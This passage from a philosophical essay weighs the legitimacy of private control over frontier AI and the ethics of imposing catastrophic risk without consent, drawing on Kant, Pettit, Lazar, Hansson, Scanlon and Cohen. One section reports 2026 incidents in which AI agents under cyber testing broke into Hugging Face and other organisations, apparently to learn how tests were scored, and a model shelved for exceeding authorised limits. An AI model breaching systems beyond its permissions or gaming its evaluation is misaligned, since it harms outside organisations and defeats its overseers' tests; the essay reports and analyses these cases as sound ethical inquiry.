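Immanuel Kant raised a different problem, about how ownership begins. Nobody is born with authority over anyone else. When I declare that a field is mine, I put everyone under a new duty to keep off it. But one person's will can't be law for everybody, because other people's freedom would depend on that person's choices. My declaration can bind them only if a will that includes everyone authorises it, which in practice requires a common legal order. This objection applies even if I use the field to feed the whole village. Samuel Pufendorf had argued more than a century earlier that equals can't restrict one another's rights merely by seizing things.

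Followers of Locke reply that an owner does not create new duties. On their view, everyone already has a duty not to take the fruits of other people's labour, and a man who gathers acorns only changes what this duty requires. The philosopher Bas van der Vossen defends a similar reply that does not rely on labour. By analogy, when I step onto a pedestrian crossing, drivers have to stop for me, but I have not made a law for them. The reply works only if people already had a duty to respect whatever others acquire in this way, and a Kantian can ask where that duty came from.

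The objection has less force against private control of AI models than against private ownership of land. A company that keeps its weights on guarded servers relies largely on duties people already have, such as the duty not to break into buildings or computers. Nobody could use the model before it existed, so keeping it private takes away no freedom they had earlier. Patents do create new duties, but legislatures enact patent law, so a common legal order has authorised those duties, at least for its own citizens. People whose governments had little say over the treaties that spread patent rights abroad have a stronger complaint.

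So Kant's argument doesn't show that the paperwork company wrongs its customers by owning its model, but it does weaken one defence of the company. If ownership binds other people only because public law authorises it, the company can't object to a new law merely because the law changes the terms of its ownership. For example, courts enforce the clause that lets the company stop serving its customers tomorrow, but a legislature could require a year's notice instead.

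### Burdening others at one's discretion

In *Social Anarchism and the Rejection of Moral Tyranny*, Spafford derives the conclusion that nobody owns natural resources from a more general principle, the moral tyranny constraint. Under this constraint, a theory of what people may and must do is acceptable only if, when everyone complies with it, no person can unilaterally, discretionarily and foreseeably leave others with less advantage than they would have had if that person had chosen differently. "Advantage" means whatever matters for a fair distribution, such as welfare or goods.

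The three adverbs limit the principle.

- An act is unilateral if the people who lose by it have not consented and cannot avoid the loss once the agent has acted.
- It is discretionary if the agent could have done something else without breaching a duty of justice.
- It is foreseeable if the agent could have expected the loss. A hiker who falls into a hidden well may oblige a passer-by to rescue him at some cost, but a caver who knowingly took the risk may not.

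Suppose that stopping the paperwork service would cost each customer $500. Spafford compares the company's choices with one another, so this loss counts even though customers would be no worse off than before the model existed. A moral theory that lets the company stop and owe nothing therefore fails the test. It would pass if the company had to compensate customers for the $500, or if they could switch without loss. It would also pass if the company had a duty to stop, perhaps because attackers were using the model to break into hospitals. Customers' consent would make a difference too, but ticking a box may not count as consent. Spafford tentatively suggests that a convention can treat an act as consent only if people who refuse still get their fair share.

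Spafford presents the constraint as a weaker version of Pettit's view. It forbids people only to remove options whose loss would leave someone worse off, whereas Pettit objects to their having the power to remove options. Unlike Pettit's view, the constraint concerns what people may do if everyone meets their obligations, so a duty to compensate satisfies it even if no court enforces the duty. The journalist would still have reason to fear a company that could ignore this duty, and Pettit would still say that the company dominates her.

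Spafford supports the constraint partly by appealing to a common libertarian complaint, that people have to pay for other people's choices. He also argues from the separateness of persons. I may accept the pain of the dentist's drill to avoid toothache later, but it doesn't follow that you may inflict pain on me to spare someone else. If even a greater benefit to others can't justify making me worse off, a mere preference can't either.

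The constraint has consequences that most people will reject. If a woman turns down a suitor and marries someone else, her free choice leaves him worse off. Spafford replies that she has no duty to marry him, but that an acceptable theory must give him other claims to offset his loss. He says the same about a shopkeeper who loses profits to a new rival. So the first village baker would have a claim to compensation, despite having no complaint on the ordinary view of competition. Spafford's view is more attractive in a case where one bystander refuses to save a drowning child and a second has to do it and ends up worse off. He says the first owes the second compensation.

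A narrower principle would keep the plausible part of Spafford's by saying only that someone who encourages others to rely on him and give up their alternatives should not be free to abandon them without notice or help. This applies to the paperwork company but not to the woman who turned down a suitor. It also avoids another consequence of the full principle, that no state has authority over people who have not consented to it. Because of that consequence, a critic who used the full principle against AI companies would also have to reject most forms of public control.

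### Who decides, how and to what end

Pettit and Spafford discuss power in general, while the philosopher Seth Lazar asks when power that people exercise through automated systems is legitimate. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) holds that one agent has power over another if it can significantly affect that person's interests, options, or beliefs and desires. How much this matters depends on how large the effects are, how much of life they cover and how many people are subject to the same agent. A slight influence on each voter can amount to great power if it reaches a whole electorate. Lazar gives the example of a model that refuses certain requests. Its developer may call this safety. Lazar accepts that this is partly true, but adds that the company is also setting rules for users and applying them automatically, and that users have no recourse.

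Lazar argues that such power raises objections even when its holder uses it well. It can limit people's freedom, places some people above others, and lets a few decide matters that a community should decide for itself. Good results might outweigh these objections, but he thinks they can fully answer the objections only if the right people hold the power and follow proper procedures when they use it.

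The paperwork company meets the standard for ends, because it serves everyone well. It fails on procedure if it can close accounts without giving reasons. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), which adopts Lazar's division, lists notice, a chance to comment, consistency, transparency and ways to contest a decision among the requirements of procedure. Lazar adds that people who persistently misuse power should face review and possible dismissal. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises his related work as holding that companies that govern people through AI owe the whole community an explanation, so that it can judge whether they are using the power properly. Explaining a decision to the customer concerned is therefore not always enough.

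The standard about who holds power is the most demanding, and Lazar illustrates it with a case from the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted contact-tracing apps, which could work well on most phones only through a system that Google and Apple had designed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but couldn't support tracing by health workers. Lazar thinks elected governments' health authorities should have made that decision, whether or not the companies struck the right balance.

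A defender of the companies could point out that they stopped governments from building a register of everyone's contacts. But even someone who is glad of that can ask what entitled two companies to decide it. It is harder to say how far this standard extends, since a newspaper editor also shapes what people believe and nobody elects her. Lazar argues that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from them. On this view, one newspaper among many doesn't need a public mandate, and an AI company may not need one either if it is also one among many.

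### Whether rivalry sets people free

The companies' best reply is that they keep overtaking one another, whereas in the example one firm serves a whole country. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of the capability lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company that mistreats its customers could soon lose them to a competitor with a better model. If so, its power over them is weak even though its contracts let it do as it likes.

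Pettit's account allows this reply. A worker with ten possible employers has little to fear from any one of them, and the law need not provide a protection that people already have. The reply succeeds for much everyday use of AI. Open-weight models strengthen it, because no company can withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. A user who can run one needs nobody's permission, although the model will be a few months behind the most advanced ones.

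But Epoch's count measures which model is ahead, and people's freedom depends on whether they can leave their provider. Marciniak points out that a customer who has adapted its data, security and staff training to one provider may find it costly to switch. He also notes that several competing models may run on the same company's cloud or depend on the same chip supplier. A customer who switches models may therefore still depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier.

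Rivals may also refuse the same people. Suppose four companies each turn down one applicant in ten. If they decide for unrelated reasons, all four will refuse only one applicant in 10,000, but if they use the same list, all four will refuse one in ten. Real companies are probably somewhere in between. The companies that screen applicants for their strongest cyber tools have similar reasons to be careful, so a security researcher rejected by one can't assume that another will accept her. People who depend on a small group of companies may be able to do without any one of them and still need the goodwill of the group.

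Competition does even less for people who are not customers. If a bank uses a model to assess loans, the AI company has to please the bank. An applicant whom the model misjudges can't switch models and can only look for a bank that uses a different one.

The competition that keeps prices low can also make companies less cautious, because a firm that holds back a risky model may lose business to one that does not. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it dropped a promise in February 2026.

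### Limits the companies set on themselves

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are the most durable of these limits. The directors they choose may stop managers from sacrificing safety to profit. But trustees and directors are all part of the organisation that has power over the journalist. She can't appeal to the trust or vote on who sits on it. The foundation has one outside check, since American state attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if one neglects its purpose. But she can't require an attorney general to act.

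In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Evaluators can discover things that outsiders would never learn, which helps with Lazar's standard of procedure. How much they limit the company depends on their terms. An evaluator who can publish findings gives the public information to act on, and one who can stop a release has real power over the company, but one who can only advise managers leaves the decisions to them.

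On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump described it as morally binding.

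We can't dismiss such promises simply because they lack legal force. Pettit himself allows that social norms and the wish to be well thought of may be enough to restrain the powerful. A public promise makes misconduct easier to notice and more embarrassing. It's unclear whether embarrassment is enough to make the powerful keep a promise when they have a lot to lose by keeping it.

Anthropic's change of policy is evidence on this point. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers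 stopped, less careful ones would set the pace, and careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The new policy relies more on publishing safety plans and risk reports.

These reasons may be good, since a pause that only hands the lead to a more reckless company might protect nobody. But Pettit asks who had the power to decide, and Anthropic did. People who had relied on the pledge could not hold the company to it, and any damage to its reputation did not prevent a record share sale nine months later.

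The pledge was therefore like a rule against firing staff for their opinions, set out in a handbook that the employer can rewrite. Such a rule is worth having, because staff know what to expect and it may last for years. But even while it lasts, they depend on the employer's willingness to keep it. On Pettit's account, a limit that a company can revoke at will makes interference less likely but does not end domination.

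Voluntary restraint counts for more on Kolodny's account. He thinks unequal power subordinates someone only if the stronger party uses its power or welcomes having it, or the weaker party submits. A modest founder may meet none of these conditions, and would then subordinate no one. But this is little help to the journalist, who cannot know whether the next chief executive will be as modest.

Amodei's promise not to bend to business or political pressure protects the public from investors who want to cut corners. But if outsiders can't influence the company, they have no way to check its power.

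### A test for any arrangement

A reader can judge whether a limit on a company's power is real by asking who may contest a decision, who hears the challenge, and what effect it has. The table applies these questions to the arrangements above and, for comparison, to unfair dismissal in a country with employment tribunals.

| Arrangement | Who can contest | Before whom | With what effect |
|---|---|---|---|
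| Ordinary customer complaint | The customer | The company | The company may change its mind |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees | The company's board | They choose most directors |
| OpenAI's foundation | The foundation, or a state attorney general | The company's board, or a court | It appoints directors, or a court may order a remedy |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | Managers, and the public if they may publish | Depends on their terms |
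| White House accord | Anyone, but only by criticism | Public opinion | Embarrassment |
| Unfair dismissal | The employee | An independent tribunal | Compensation, or the job back |

The employee is in a much stronger position than the customer, even though the employer still owns the business and makes a profit. She can start the process herself, someone other than her employer decides, and the employer has to obey. An arrangement that lacks any one of these three features leaves the final decision to the company.

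The question about effect is the easiest to overlook, because companies can consult people without giving up any power. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) adapt Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation in public decisions. On their lowest rung, people are consumers who may fill in a survey. On the next, a company takes some advice from users but keeps control of how its model behaves. Mushkani and his colleagues want communities to share in decisions about a system's aims and acceptable risks, which is much more than a right of appeal.

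The journalist needs less than that. If she could appeal the closure of her account to an independent body with the power to make the company restore it, she could write her article without fear of losing her tools. The company would keep its shares, profits and model, and she would still have no say over which model it builds next or how fast.

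## Judging risks imposed without consent

A right of appeal would make the journalist's account safer, but it would not protect her if the company's next model did serious damage, and it would do nothing for a farmer who has never used AI. AI may have made both of them richer, but they could still object that a company is risking their lives or property without asking them.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) makes this complaint with a story about a taxi. A family's taxi is waiting at a canal bridge that has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. Nobody knew the probability that the model would cause a catastrophe, billions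 of lives were at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the driver, had asked almost nobody for permission. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. But a useful model is also worth far more than five minutes, which counts in favor of release.

The argument holds only if the risk is substantial. Häggström would not object to a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of extinction, but he puts the present risk in double-digit percentages and thinks developers must show that it is small. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

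Experts also give high figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk from AI. Even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, they gave every kind of risk more than a 5 percent probability of a catastrophic result, and gave five kinds more than 10 percent. Nobody can check these judgments against past frequencies, and a catastrophe need not mean extinction.

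The fact that no catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 doesn't settle whether the release was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of sending a heavy load across a bridge that has a 50 percent chance of collapsing. Most people would say that decision was wrong even if the bridge held.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders proposes rules for the people who make such decisions. He worked at OpenAI for three years on keeping advanced AI under control. One rule is to seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and at least to involve people who have no money or power at stake. Another is to impose significant risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Saunders suggests that the benefits might have to be ten times the harms, to allow for errors, and that independent reviewers should check the case. He would not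 accept a model that had shown a catastrophic ability if its developers had suppressed the behaviour without understanding it.

### Incidents that reached outsiders in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber abilities, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI published its own report and paused part of its training for two weeks.

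At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Another incident that year involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An intrusion into such a portal can wrong the patients whose records are kept there even if they lose no money, just as the hospital clerk wronged the neighbour by reading her file.

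Hugging Face has a complaint that doesn't depend on a theory of risk. It had a right to decide who entered its systems, and OpenAI's agents entered them without permission. OpenAI is less blameworthy because it did not intend this, but its lack of intent does not cancel a claim to compensation.

The break-ins matter for the argument about risk because they happened during tests, which companies present as the stage that protects the public before a release. Häggström points out that testers have to run a model before they know whether it is safe, so the test itself can be dangerous. The break-ins show that this danger can reach outsiders. They are much weaker evidence about the probability of extinction, which depends on abilities and motives that these agents may not have had.

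### Why consent cannot come from everyone

If I may not break your arm, it seems that I also may not do something that might break it unless you agree. But everyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that somebody there will be hurt. If each resident could refuse, nobody could drive. You could also stop me heating my house with coal, since the smoke might make you ill. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. (A veto that comes from owning something jointly is a separate matter.)

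The 2023 online essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* faces the same difficulty. It compares the builders of very advanced AI to a surgeon who drugs a short-sighted stranger and corrects his eyesight. Even if the operation succeeds, the surgeon has taken away the stranger's choice. One commenter replied that the basic argument would also condemn industrialisation, which changed the lives of millions of people who had no say in it.

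One solution is to require consent only when the probability of harm is above some threshold. Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could justify such a threshold. The tradition he worked in holds that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Since it sets no minimum size for certain harms, it is hard to see how it could justify a minimum probability for uncertain ones. A small chance of a large harm is different from a small harm, but that difference doesn't determine where the threshold should be.

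Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, judges risks by the reasons for imposing them instead of drawing a line. He argues that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that slightly endanger others. To decide between these rights, he compares two general rules. Permitting everyone to impose a certain risk may damage people's well-being too much, and prohibiting it may take away too much of their freedom.

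On this test, building frontier AI looks different from driving. A ban on driving would restrict nearly every adult's daily life, while a ban on training the largest models would directly restrict a few companies. It would also deprive many other people of benefits, and the companies can offer those benefits as a reason for taking the risk. But they can't claim that ordinary freedom would be impossible unless they could train these models. The paralysis problem shows that we can't require consent to every risk, but consent may still be required for some. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy treats it as obvious that some risks are permissible only with the consent of the person exposed and others without it.

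### Paying people for the risk

If developers can't ask everyone for consent, perhaps they could pay anyone they harm. Nozick finds several faults in a system that lets people violate each other's rights as long as they pay full compensation, which is enough to leave the victim no worse off.

Compensation may be unfair even if it covers the loss. Suppose a woman would have accepted $100 for the use of her field, and a company would have paid up to $500. If the company uses the field without her agreement and pays her $100, it keeps the whole gain from the exchange. Nozick therefore distinguishes full compensation, which only covers the loss, from market compensation, the price the two would have reached by bargaining.

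Fear is another problem. A man might tell you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. Even if you think $2,000 would make up for a broken arm, you would probably spend the month afraid. If he never touches you, he pays you nothing for the fear. So a society that permits such acts leaves many frightened people uncompensated, and Nozick thinks this can justify prohibiting the acts. He adds that money may not make up for some injuries, and that the person who causes an injury may be unable to pay.

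Nozick also thought a dominant protection agency could stop people from enforcing their own rights because this endangered others, but had to compensate them for it (Fraser Institute, *The Essential Robert Nozick*, 2023). If we extended that principle to AI, a state that stopped a company from training a model might owe the company compensation. In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026), Warren argues that Nozick's justification of the state fails at every step, so anyone who applies the principle to AI needs to defend it separately.

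A hypothetical estimate of the cost of compensating people for a global risk could start with the world's population, about 8.2 billion, and a value of $10 million per statistical life, roughly the figure American regulators use.

| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths | Payment per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,200 | $10 | $82 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | $1,000 | $8.2 trillion |
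| 1 in 100 | 82 million | $100,000 | $820 trillion |

The world produces about $120 trillion of goods and services a year, so compensation for a 1 percent risk would take nearly seven years of world output, which no company could pay. If Anthropic's shareholders had given away the entire company, worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, each person in the world would have received $183. At the same rate, that would compensate them for a risk of about 1 in 55,000.

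Even $820 trillion is not a reliable price, because the value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their chance of dying that year. Together they receive $10 million and on average one of them dies, but none of them agreed to die for $10 million. As the risk grows, people usually demand more for each additional bit of it, because they are less likely to live to spend the money. Many would accept no sum for certain death. A 1 percent risk is a hundred times what these workers accepted, but a hundred times their extra pay, $100,000, may be far too little for most people. Someone very poor might accept much less because she badly needs the money, but that would not show that the price is fair.

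The expected number of deaths is also misleading. Hansson (2004) notes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that averages are a good guide to road deaths because there are so many accidents that chance evens out. That doesn't happen in a single gamble with the whole world. If there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies and a 1 percent chance that all 8.2 billion people do, the expected number of deaths is 82 million, which is not a possible result. If everyone dies, nobody can pay or receive compensation.

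Laws that make companies liable for damage have the same gap. In a 2024 letter about a Californian AI bill, Anthropic said that under a system based on liability, sceptics could ignore catastrophic risks "at their own peril". Saunders objects that other people would be in peril too. He also expects a catastrophe to come from a company that miscalculated the risk or didn't believe in it, and the prospect of paying damages would not deter such a company.

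So compensation can deal with a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim survives and the company can afford to pay, but it can't make a substantial risk of extinction acceptable to people who haven't agreed to it.

### Exchanging risks fairly

Hansson instead starts from a right not to be exposed to risks by other people and asks when something else overrides it. It is not enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks, because one person could then bear all the danger while another got all the benefit. But requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would again rule out ordinary activities, since a stranger who drives through my town puts me at risk without benefiting me.

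Hansson's solution is to look at the whole exchange of risks and benefits. I accept the danger from your car, and you accept the danger from mine. The risks can differ in kind. A factory near my home may make something that only you use, while a factory near yours makes something that only I use. He adds that the exchange must be fair. Otherwise a society could give all its dangerous work to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society. He concludes that we may expose a person to a risk only within a fair overall exchange from which that person gains.

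Frontier AI does not easily meet this condition. In the earlier example of four people, private control brought the displaced worker 1 point and the person abroad nothing. All four would be equally exposed to a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the person abroad would bear that risk for no gain and the worker would bear it for almost none. Drivers impose similar risks on each other, but the person abroad cannot impose a comparable risk on the owner.

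A defender can say that this looks at AI too narrowly, because the person abroad has probably benefited from vaccines and mobile phones that other people developed without asking her, and AI may bring her new medicines. Hansson's rule does allow such exchanges across different technologies. But if past vaccines can justify present risks from AI, then almost any activity would be allowed, however dangerous. Spafford's objection to the nurse who planted a metal sphere during a life-saving operation applies here. We could have the vaccines without the risk from AI, so AI's defenders need to point to benefits that depend on taking that risk. If they can, then under Hansson's rule they would also have to make sure that people like the worker and the person abroad get a fair share of those benefits.

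### What each person could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, known as contractualism, we compare one person's objection with another's and never add objections together. So it would be wrong to kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of them has an objection as strong as Bob's.

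A person's objection is harder to identify when the harm is only possible. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates two ways to judge such an objection with an example about air travel. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million chance over a lifetime of severe injury from falling debris, so about ten will be hurt. If we judge before the planes take off, each person can object only to a tiny risk, which matters less than passengers' loss of air travel would. If we judge as if the injuries had already happened, somebody can object to losing an arm, which is a stronger objection than any passenger has.

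Endörfer prefers to judge risks from the point of view after the harm has happened, with compensation for the injured. Suppose air travel gives each of ten million people a one in a million risk of losing an arm, and a farmer named Jeb loses his. He would need $500,000 to make up for the loss, so his risk was worth 50 cents before the accident. If risks were judged only beforehand, the airlines could pay each person 50 cents and owe Jeb nothing more, which Endörfer calls callous. If they have to pay Jeb the $500,000, he can no longer reasonably reject air travel, so the stricter test still permits it. Rüger also rejects judging risks beforehand, at least in the version that the philosopher Johann Frick defends.

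The later point of view works less well for extinction, because there would be no survivors to compensate. Endörfer also gives a harm its full weight only if somebody is almost certain to suffer it. Somebody among ten million people under flight paths almost certainly will, whereas a 1 percent chance that everyone dies leaves a 99 percent chance that nobody does. Endörfer says philosophers disagree about how to discount a harm in such cases, so the stricter test gives no clear answer about the greatest risk.

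Judging beforehand also has a strange result. Each of 8.2 billion people can object to a 1 percent chance of death. Suppose AI might help cure one patient's disease, and a delay would raise her chance of dying by 20 percentage points. Her objection to the delay is stronger than any other person's objection to the risk. Because the contractualist may not add the others' objections together, he would have to let the company go ahead for her sake. I doubt many people would accept that.

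Endörfer takes a requirement from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai that gives a better answer. People can reasonably reject a risky practice if a similar benefit was available at lower risk. Perhaps researchers could help the patient almost as quickly with a specialised medical system, or with a general model that the company had tested for longer. If so, the other 8.2 billion people can object that the extra risk was unnecessary, and the patient has little reason to disagree. People can make this objection without agreeing on an acceptable level of risk, but they need evidence about the safer alternatives, and the companies hold most of it.

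### Whether a majority can consent for everyone

Häggström accepts that individual vetoes would halt technological progress. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a leading issue and voters are well informed about it. Hansson would not call this informed consent, because people who lose the vote can't opt out.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not define that phrase, which could mean a bare majority or something close to unanimity, in one country or across the world.

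Polls suggest that the public has not yet bought in. Häggström cites reports from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the institute published in October 2025, 64 percent said superhuman AI should not be built until it is proved safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns on the subject, and the 64 percent combines people who would accept superhuman AI under conditions with people who never would. Even so, the result is evidence against any claim that the public has tacitly agreed. But a poll can't substitute for a public decision, because respondents answer in a few seconds and nobody has to live with the result.

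Suppose a well-informed majority did vote in favour. A majority can bind dissenters on many questions of risk, such as speed limits. People who want a lower limit share the roads with everyone else, so one rule must apply to all. They also benefit from the roads and may win the next vote. These reasons are weaker for a gamble with everyone's life. If it fails, everyone dies, including those who voted against it, and there is no next vote. A majority's approval is therefore more persuasive for a small risk with widely shared benefits than for a large risk.

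A vote against development also binds people who disagree, including patients who hoped for a cure. Most of them would lose only time, since a later vote could lift the ban, but some of the patients would die before then. Either result therefore leaves some dissenters with a serious complaint, though the ban at least keeps the question open for most people.

The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so even a unanimous American vote to accept the risk would leave out almost everyone exposed to it. Other governments could consent for their citizens by treaty, though some were not elected.

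### The argument from less careful rivals

Developers often reply that if they stopped, others would take the same risks with less care. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this reason when it dropped its pledge to pause. The argument can be sound. A passenger who takes the wheel of a runaway bus exposes everyone on board to the risk of his driving, but they are safer than they were with nobody steering.

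The argument depends on whether the careful company's model replaces the careless company's model or is released alongside it. Suppose that a careless company, left alone, would release a model with a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a careful company's model would have a 1 percent chance. If the careful model keeps the other off the market, the risk falls from 3 percent to 1. If both companies release their models and the risks are independent, the combined risk is almost 4 percent. Competition might make the careless company hurry, raising its risk to 4 percent and the combined risk to almost 5. The careful company would then need about an even chance of keeping the careless model off the market to leave everyone as safe as before.

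Companies that lost the lead in AI capability have kept releasing models, so recent experience gives little reason to expect a careful company to displace its rivals. It may still reduce risk in other ways, such as discovering safety methods that rivals adopt or finding flaws in widely used software before attackers do. The company would have to show that this work needs a frontier model and that its benefits outweigh the harm from the extra competition.

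Saunders suggests how to tell a sincere version of the argument from an excuse. A company that races should write down the conditions under which it would stop. It should also find out how close its rivals are, since some may be keeping up only by copying it, and estimate how much worse a rival's victory would be. It should seriously try the alternatives, beginning with negotiation. Anthropic's policy partly meets the first requirement, since it makes pausing depend on having a significant lead, but when leads last a few weeks, that condition may never be met.

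Companies can also withhold a model without waiting for their rivals to do the same. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Withholding one release is a much smaller step than leaving the AI race, but it shows that competition had not forced OpenAI to release the model.

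Häggström says companies that race because others will are like people who overuse a common pasture because their neighbours do. Each company may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but together they still create the danger. That gives outsiders a complaint against legislators as well as companies, since only a law, and eventually an international agreement, could make all the companies stop at once.

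### When a state takes the risk

Public control would not by itself remove any of this. A government laboratory could train the same model and lose control of it in the same kind of test. The clearest precedent for risking everyone's life was a state project, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb for the American government. Before the first test, its physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, and the government went ahead with the test in July 1945. In their report on the question, published after the test, they still called further work "highly desirable". Saunders writes that the calculations had settled the matter beyond reasonable doubt, but a commenter on his essay replied that Enrico Fermi and others kept checking them until the day of the test.

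Saunders points out that Congress knew almost nothing about the project, and that a petition from scientists about how to use the bomb never reached President Truman. The people of other countries, who would have died too if the physicists had been wrong, had no say.

Private control adds a particular danger because the people who decide whether a risk is acceptable may become very rich if they accept it. But officials also have reasons to take risks, such as fear of a foreign enemy, and can keep secrets more easily than companies can. A public laboratory would treat outsiders better only if someone without a stake in the project could examine the evidence and stop the work.

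## Testing joint ownership, where everyone has a veto

Joint ownership would let every owner stop the work, so even one who contributes nothing but consent could insist on terms. Cohen, who criticized Nozick partly for never considering this starting point, worked out what terms two joint owners would reach.

### Able and Infirm

In the second part of his 1986 article, Cohen imagines two people, Able and Infirm, who are alone in the world. Each owns himself, and they own the land jointly. Able can grow food if he may use the land, but Infirm can't produce anything. Both are rational and care only about their own welfare, so neither would refuse out of spite or give way out of kindness. If nobody farms, both die, and Cohen assumes that Able would die no later than Infirm. Otherwise Able could become sole owner by waiting for Infirm to die.

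What they agree on depends on how much Able can produce. If each needs one loaf a day to survive, the outcomes in Cohen's five cases are as follows.

| What Able can produce in a day | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than one loaf | Both die, whatever they agree |
| Enough for one person but not for two | Infirm lets Able work and dies, since refusing would gain him nothing |
| Exactly two loaves | Infirm refuses unless he gets one, and both barely survive |
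| A fixed amount above two loaves | They bargain over who gets the extra |
| An amount above two loaves that Able can vary | They bargain over the extra and over how much Able works |

Cohen argues that in the last two cases Able gets nothing extra for his talent as such, even though he does all the producing. Able controls two things that farming requires, his labour and his consent to the use of the land, while Infirm controls only his consent. But if either refuses, no food is produced, so each can threaten the other with the same loss. Cohen compares them to two people who want to buy something that costs $101, when one has $100 and the other has $1. They can't buy it without the last dollar, so the person with $100 can't use his larger contribution to demand a larger share.

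Able can still ask to be compensated for his work. Suppose the crop is worth 100 and doing the work is as bad for him as losing 20. Then they have 80 to gain between them. If they split that gain evenly, Able gets 60 (his 40 plus 20 for the work) and Infirm gets 40. If Able instead enjoyed farming, but smoke from his fires made Infirm ill and that was as bad for Infirm as losing 20, Infirm would get the 60, because the extra 20 compensates whoever bears the burden.

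### What each side gets without a deal

A common rule for predicting or judging a bargain is that each party gets its no-deal payoff, which is what it would have if the talks failed, plus an equal part of the remaining surplus. If *S* is the amount to divide, *D* is the sum of all the no-deal payoffs and *n* is the number of parties, then a party whose own no-deal payoff is *d* receives

*d + (S − D) / n*

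If two sides have $100 to divide and neither gets anything without a deal, each gets $50. If one side could get $40 on its own and the other nothing, the deal adds only $60. Each side gets half of that, so the split is $70 and $30. The mathematician John Nash derived a more general solution in 1950, which gives these results when both sides value each extra dollar equally.

An AI developer can take Able's place in this bargain, with the public negotiating as one body in Infirm's. If the developer could earn *d* without the public's consent, the public gets half of 100 − *d*, which is 30 when *d* is 40 and 10 when *d* is 80. A developer that may lawfully train on open knowledge with chips it has bought can earn the whole 100 alone, so it has no reason to pay for anyone's agreement. The public's share in this kind of bargain comes entirely from its veto, and at present only a law could give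 it one. The developer could then weaken the veto by moving to a country without such a law.

A developer needs customers, engineers and suppliers, and this dependence also lowers its no-deal payoff. But it can usually replace any one of them. Cohen warns in a note that socialists and left-wing liberals tend to exaggerate the dependence of more productive people on less productive ones.

The formula also explains the joint ownership figures in the earlier four-person example. Each person has 100 points without a deal, and an agreed model brings the total to 460. The surplus of 60 gives each of them 15 more. But if the law lets the owner go ahead alone, he has 400 points without a deal and would gain nothing from a joint project worth 460 in total.

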